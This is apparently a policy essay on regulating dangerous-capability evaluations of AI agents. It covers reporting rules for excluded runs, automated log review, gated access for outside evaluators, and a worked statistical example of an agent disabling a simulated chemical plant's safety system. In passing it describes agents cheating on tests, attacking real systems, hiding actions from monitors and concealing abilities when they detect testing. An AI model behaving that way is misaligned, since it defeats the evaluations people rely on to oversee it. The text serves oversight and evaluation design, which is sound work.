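Nobody can foresee everything an AI agent might do, as Kirgis and colleagues stress, so rules written beforehand need a general clause for unforeseen faults. Such a clause is easy to abuse, so someone other than the developer should apply it, as happens in the US Army's scoring conferences. The developer's engineers know the test best and should explain what went wrong, but they shouldn't have the final vote. Palia and colleagues also want the record to include any serious disagreement among reviewers. The report can then give the result with and without the disputed runs, as METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

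As AISI's incident showed, developers should have to report what an agent did in a run even if they exclude that run from the score. For example, if an agent attacks a real company during a run with faulty instructions, the developer can set the run aside but should still have to report the attack.

### Which events to report at once

Under the European code, deadlines for reporting incidents depend on harm that has already occurred. A rule for tests would have to list results instead. The list could include:

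- usable help towards a weapon that could kill many people
- control of a simulated system whose real equivalent protects lives
- any action against real people or computers outside the test
- an attempt to hide actions from the people or software monitoring the model

Prompt reporting matters because the developer may already be using the model internally or may be about to release it. Once the model is released, the authority can't ask for more tests or a delay.

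Testers provoke this kind of behaviour on purpose, so the rule also has to prevent a flood of useless reports like the one that reached the FDA's cancer office. It could require a prompt report for the first verified event of each kind for each model, and further prompt reports only if the events became clearly more frequent or more severe. Periodic reports could give the number of repeats.

The deadline also needs a fixed starting point. If it started only when the developer confirmed an event, the developer could delay it by leaving transcripts unread. The rule could allow a few days after confirmation and also set a longer limit that starts with the run.

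### Reading very large logs

Suppose an authority receives 500 transcripts of a million tokens each, or about 375 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 25,000 hours, which is about 14 years of full-time work.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs makes a similar point about the six METR researchers who now have access to Anthropic's internal records. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up, while other material goes unreviewed. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute.

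No authority will read everything. The FDA chooses which raw data to review based on risk. For AI logs, software can search for suspicious passages and people can check what it finds. If there are three severe events and the search has a 90% chance of detecting each one independently, it will find all three 73% of the time and miss all three 0.1% of the time. A fairly good search is therefore enough to establish that an ability exists, but it may not give the right count of events. The chance of missing all three is much higher if the events look alike, because the search may then miss them for the same reason.

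The authority should use its own search software, or at least software the developer hasn't adjusted. It also needs staff who can recognize a dangerous result in biology or computer security, but few public bodies can match the salaries developers pay such people.

### Keeping developers from testing less

Economists have explained why a duty to disclose can discourage optional tests. AI developers can also, less visibly, run a required test without trying hard to elicit the model's capabilities. Giving a model poor tools or too little time can make it look less capable, whereas a company can't easily make a battery last longer by testing it lazily.

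An authority can require certain tests, with a minimum budget for each run and a minimum score on the positive control. Developers could fairly object that any list of required tests will be out of date within months. The authority also needs outside evaluators who can choose their own tests, so that a developer can't avoid a bad result by declining to look for it.

### What a transcript can give away

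There are four main hazards in releasing the records of AI tests.

The most serious problem is that a transcript of a successful attack may be instructions for carrying it out. Charnock and colleagues mention information about particular pathogens and about weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Unlike a patient's file, a dangerous transcript becomes more harmful as the test becomes more realistic, so the transcripts an authority most needs to see are often ones nobody should publish.

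Transcripts can also reveal trade secrets, such as how the developer organises an agent's tools and instructions. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass this knowledge from one to another.

An agent with internet access may collect real names, e-mails or passwords, and if it breaks into a computer system, the transcript may contain the victim's files. Personal data is a smaller problem in a closed simulation with invented people. Redaction can remove useful evidence, as it can in the narratives of patients' deaths.

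Finally, publication can spoil the test. If the tasks and solutions enter the training data of later models, those models may memorise the answers or learn to recognise the test. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep unpublished sets of test questions under controlled access. Developers could also publish transcripts from retired tests, which no longer need to stay secret, provided the transcripts don't teach dangerous methods.

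### Publication, redaction and gated access

| | Publication | Redaction before publication | Gated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check the developer | Anyone | Anyone, using what remains | Named evaluators |
| Risk of teaching an attack | High | Lower, if the redactor recognises every dangerous detail | Low, unless an evaluator leaks |
| Risk of spoiling the test | High | Moderate | Low |
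| Main weakness | Nobody can take the material back | The developer may remove the most important evidence | The public has to trust a few people |

Gated access is the best option for transcripts of severe events, but only if evaluators can see the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of outside access. At the lowest, which they consider the minimum under the European code, evaluators receive only statements about the developer's internal test runs. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The middle level adds a detailed description of the methods, and only the highest includes full internal reports and transcripts. At the two lower levels, an evaluator would have to take the developer's word for what happened in an excluded run.

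Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage the risk of leaks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire, reading rooms on the developer's premises, confidentiality agreements and a log of who opened which file.

Evaluators' reports have often omitted the details readers need to judge such arrangements. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the developer had chosen and paid the evaluators.

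In October 2026 Anthropic went further than most of these earlier arrangements. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it is giving outside evaluators deep access instead. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the METR team received company laptops, office space and internal tools. The team doesn't get customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, still need its approval to publish.

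An early test of these terms came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. The assessment covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is commercially sensitive, so redactions in a report on a dangerous-capability evaluation might be lighter.

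The right to disclose that evidence was redacted proved valuable, because readers know they are relying on METR's judgement and not on evidence they can check. Without that right, they might have thought the published evidence was complete. But a developer that controls the redactions can still keep an embarrassing run out of the public report. A better rule would let the developer remove details of how an attack worked, but never the number of runs, the exclusions or the fact that a severe event occurred.

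OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. These arrangements are voluntary, so each developer decides how much access to give.

### Tests without an agreed pass mark

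The emergency battery had to last 30 minutes, so everyone could see that run 6 had failed. Dangerous-capability evaluations rarely have a limit that developers and authorities both accept, and Palia and colleagues argue that no single passing score would suit every decision. A duty to report "failed" runs would mean little for AI, which is another reason to define the duty by a list of events.

Precise limits can also be impractical. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the example of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. To meet that standard, a developer would need about 4,600 runs of each task with no successes. Since realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, each task would require that many conversations with people.

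Kaur derives a limit from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean runs if the test must distinguish a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 0.5% rate, and about 92,000 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%. The method makes people state their assumptions, but an authority and a developer could disagree by a factor of ten about how much worse an unsafe release would be, and never settle it.

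### Models that change and models that notice the test

A drug has the same chemical formula ten years after its approval, but an AI developer may replace its model within months. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly even during the 20 business days that outside evaluators are supposed to have. Staufer and colleagues want every evaluation report to state what would make it obsolete, such as substantial further training or new tools.

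A test result showing a dangerous ability should stay valid for longer than a clean result. A clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next, because the new version may be more capable. A verified dangerous ability is more likely to persist, because further training may only teach the model to refuse, and someone may find a way around the refusal. It would be sensible to assume the next version still has the ability until the developer shows otherwise.

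Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Kaur explains why this weakens clean results in particular. If a model hides an ability whenever it thinks someone is testing it, 500 clean runs may reflect one decision rather than 500 independent results. The positive control can also mislead, because a reference model that doesn't hide its ability makes the test look more sensitive than it is. A severe success is still good evidence of ability, because a model can't carry out an attack that is beyond it.

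It is less certain that the model would do the same outside the test. It might attack a simulated plant because it has detected that the plant isn't real. The score can't show this, but the transcript might if it records the model's reasoning. An authority has an even stronger reason to ask for transcripts if it wants to know what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

### A campaign of 500 runs

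Suppose a developer tests an agent 500 times on the simulated control network of a chemical plant, with a four-hour limit on each run. A severe event is one in which the agent switches off the plant's safety system, and this happens three times. In 20 runs, a software fault disables the time limit, so the developer excludes them under a rule it wrote beforehand. Two of the three severe events occur in those excluded runs.

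| | Without the excluded runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe events | 1 in 480 | 3 in 500 |
| Observed rate | 0.21% | 0.60% |
| 95% upper limit | About 1.0% | About 1.5% |
| Expected events in a million uses | About 2,100 | 6,000 |
| Events in a million uses at the upper limit | About 9,800 | About 15,400 |

The last two rows assume that the runs are independent, that the developer noticed every severe event, and that the model and its safeguards stay the same. They also assume that every use is an attack like the one in the test, which is far too pessimistic for a product that most people use for ordinary work. If one use in 10,000 is such an attack, a million uses include 100 attacks. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 19% at the lower observed rate and 45% at the higher one.

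The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. If the true rate were 0.21%, three or more events would occur in about 9% of campaigns of 500 runs. Two of the three events happened in the excluded runs, which is much more suspicious. If the exclusions were unrelated to the events, this would happen in only about one in 220 campaigns. Either the fault helped the agent, or someone excluded those runs because of what happened in them. The written rule and the record of the fault would let an authority determine which happened.

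Here the fault probably helped the agent, which succeeded in 2 of 20 runs (10%) with extra time. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 1% and 32%. A real attacker has no four-hour limit, so these may be the most important runs in the campaign. The developer was right to leave them out of a score for four-hour attempts, but it should report them separately and run more tests without the limit.

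The one severe event among the 480 valid runs already shows that the agent can cause such an event. If the developer had found a reason to exclude that run too, its report would have shown no events in 479 runs and an upper limit of 0.6%, with no sign that the agent could cause one.

| Level of disclosure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The developer only keeps the records | Nothing, unless an inspector asks |
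| It declares that the runs exist | That it started 500 runs and excluded 20 |
| It gives the authority a summary | One event in 480 runs, or all three if the duty covers excluded runs |
| It gives the authority the raw data | How the agent succeeded, whether it needed the extra time, and perhaps an event that the developer missed |
| It gives vetted evaluators gated access | Much the same, to people who can also check the authority's work |
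| It publishes everything | All of the above to everyone, including a method of attacking a chemical plant |

Five transcripts chosen at random would include at least one of the three events only 3% of the time. But the public could make the calculations above without the transcripts if the developer published just the number of runs, the reason for each exclusion, the severe events, and which of those events happened in excluded runs.
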